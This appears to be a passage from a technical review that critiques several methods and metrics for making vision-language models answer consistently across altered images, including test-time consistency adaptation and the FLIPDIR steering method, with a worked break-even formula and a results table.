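Sadanandan and Behzadan suggest rewarding consistency only when the answer differs from the one the model gives without the image. This would stop a model from earning the reward by ignoring the image, but it would also withhold the reward from every right answer the model could have guessed. A model trained this way might learn to contradict its guesses. Rewarding right answers to pairs like those in VisualFLIP would avoid the problem, but it requires gold answers.

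Chou and colleagues' test-time consistency method adjusts the model while it is answering. It gives the model several equivalent versions of an input, such as a photograph in different styles, and updates the model's parameters in one to four small steps. The objective pulls the probability distributions for the different versions together and pulls every answer towards a consensus, which is the most frequent answer in the largest group of similar answers.

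Neither part of the procedure uses the gold answer. Suppose a photograph shows a railway station, and the model describes three of the four restyled versions as an airport and the fourth as a station. The consensus is "airport", so a successful adjustment changes the one correct answer to "airport". Consistency rises to 100 per cent and accuracy falls to zero. When most of the original answers are right, the same procedure improves both consistency and accuracy.

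The first part of the objective also rewards certainty. It uses cross-entropy, which for two distributions p and q equals

CE(p, q) = H(p) + KL(p ‖ q),

where H(p) measures how uncertain p is and KL(p ‖ q) measures how far q is from p. The sum falls when the distributions become more alike, but also when the model becomes more certain, whether or not it is right. In one version of the method, the number of steps also depends on consistency, because the method keeps whichever step produced the most similar answers.

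Chou and colleagues report higher consistency and a higher overall score on all three MM-R3 tasks, including the one with restyled images. The overall score is the harmonic mean of a correctness score and a consistency score, so it can rise when only consistency improves. For example, if correctness stays at 40 while consistency rises from 50 to 80, the overall score rises from 44.4 to 53.3. Readers need the separate correctness scores to tell whether the answers got better.

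Longer training on a model's own consensus answers can do lasting harm. *When Does Consensus Mean Correctness?* (2026), an earlier paper by Khanbayov and Kurban, found that this kind of fine-tuning made models' answers more consistent while their knowledge declined. Yet combining a model's answers across several drawings of the same chart worked better than every alternative they compared it with. Agreement was useful for choosing among existing answers, but it stopped being a good sign of correctness once training rewarded it.

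Jung and colleagues take a third approach, which does not change the model's parameters. Their method, FLIPDIR, compares pairs of images on which the model gave different answers and finds the main directions in which the model's internal state moved between the two. When the model processes a new image and the margin between its top two tokens is small, FLIPDIR shrinks the part of the internal state that lies along those directions. The researchers have to estimate the directions separately for each model, set of questions and kind of visual change.

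The evaluation of FLIPDIR uses VISFLIP, which sorts altered images by whether they changed the answer of the model being tested. The target is always the model's original answer to the unaltered image, right or wrong. Clean preservation is the share of answers to unaltered images that stay the same when FLIPDIR is switched on. Stable preservation is the same share for altered images that had not changed the answer. Recovery is the share of changed answers that return to the original. The table shows four of the 18 settings.

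| Model and questions | Visual change | Clean preservation | Stable preservation | Recovery | Break-even flip rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B, robot scenes | Exposure | 92.5% | 93.2% | 67.3% | 9% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B, physics | Exposure | 87.4% | 87.9% | 64.5% | 16% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B, medical images | Contrast and brightness curve | 79.7% | 84.2% | 54.5% | 22% |
| Gemma-3-12B, physics | Exposure | 70.2% | 69.1% | 50.0% | 38% |

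FLIPDIR reversed half to two thirds of the flips in these settings, but it also changed many answers that had been stable. On the physics questions, it changed about 30 per cent of Gemma's answers to unaltered images.

Whether it makes answers more consistent overall depends on how many would have flipped without it. If a share r of answers would flip, FLIPDIR recovers r × F of them and disturbs (1 − r)(1 − N) of the others, where F is recovery and N is stable preservation. It increases agreement with the original answers only if

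r > (1 − N) / (1 − N + F).

The last column of the table gives this break-even point, which is approximate because the images in VISFLIP may not be typical of their groups. For Qwen on the physics questions, more than 16 per cent of answers would have to flip under a single exposure change. The published any-flip rate doesn't show whether that many do, because it is compatible with a mean flip rate anywhere from 3.2 to 47.6 per cent.

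Jung and colleagues rank methods by the harmonic mean of the three scores. FLIPDIR beat the best alternative by an average of 2.8 points on this scale. The unmodified model scores zero, even though it preserves every stable answer, because the flipped group is defined as the answers it failed to keep. The scale is therefore suitable for comparing correction methods, but not for deciding whether to use one.

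The scores also don't show whether the restored answers are correct, and Jung and colleagues say they are measuring robustness, not accuracy. Gemma was wrong on more than half of the unaltered physics images, so many of the answers that FLIPDIR tries to restore are errors. Recovery counts every undone flip as a success, even when the flip was helpful and undoing it restores a wrong answer. Reporting recovery separately for harmful and helpful flips would show how much of the gain in consistency is also a gain in accuracy.
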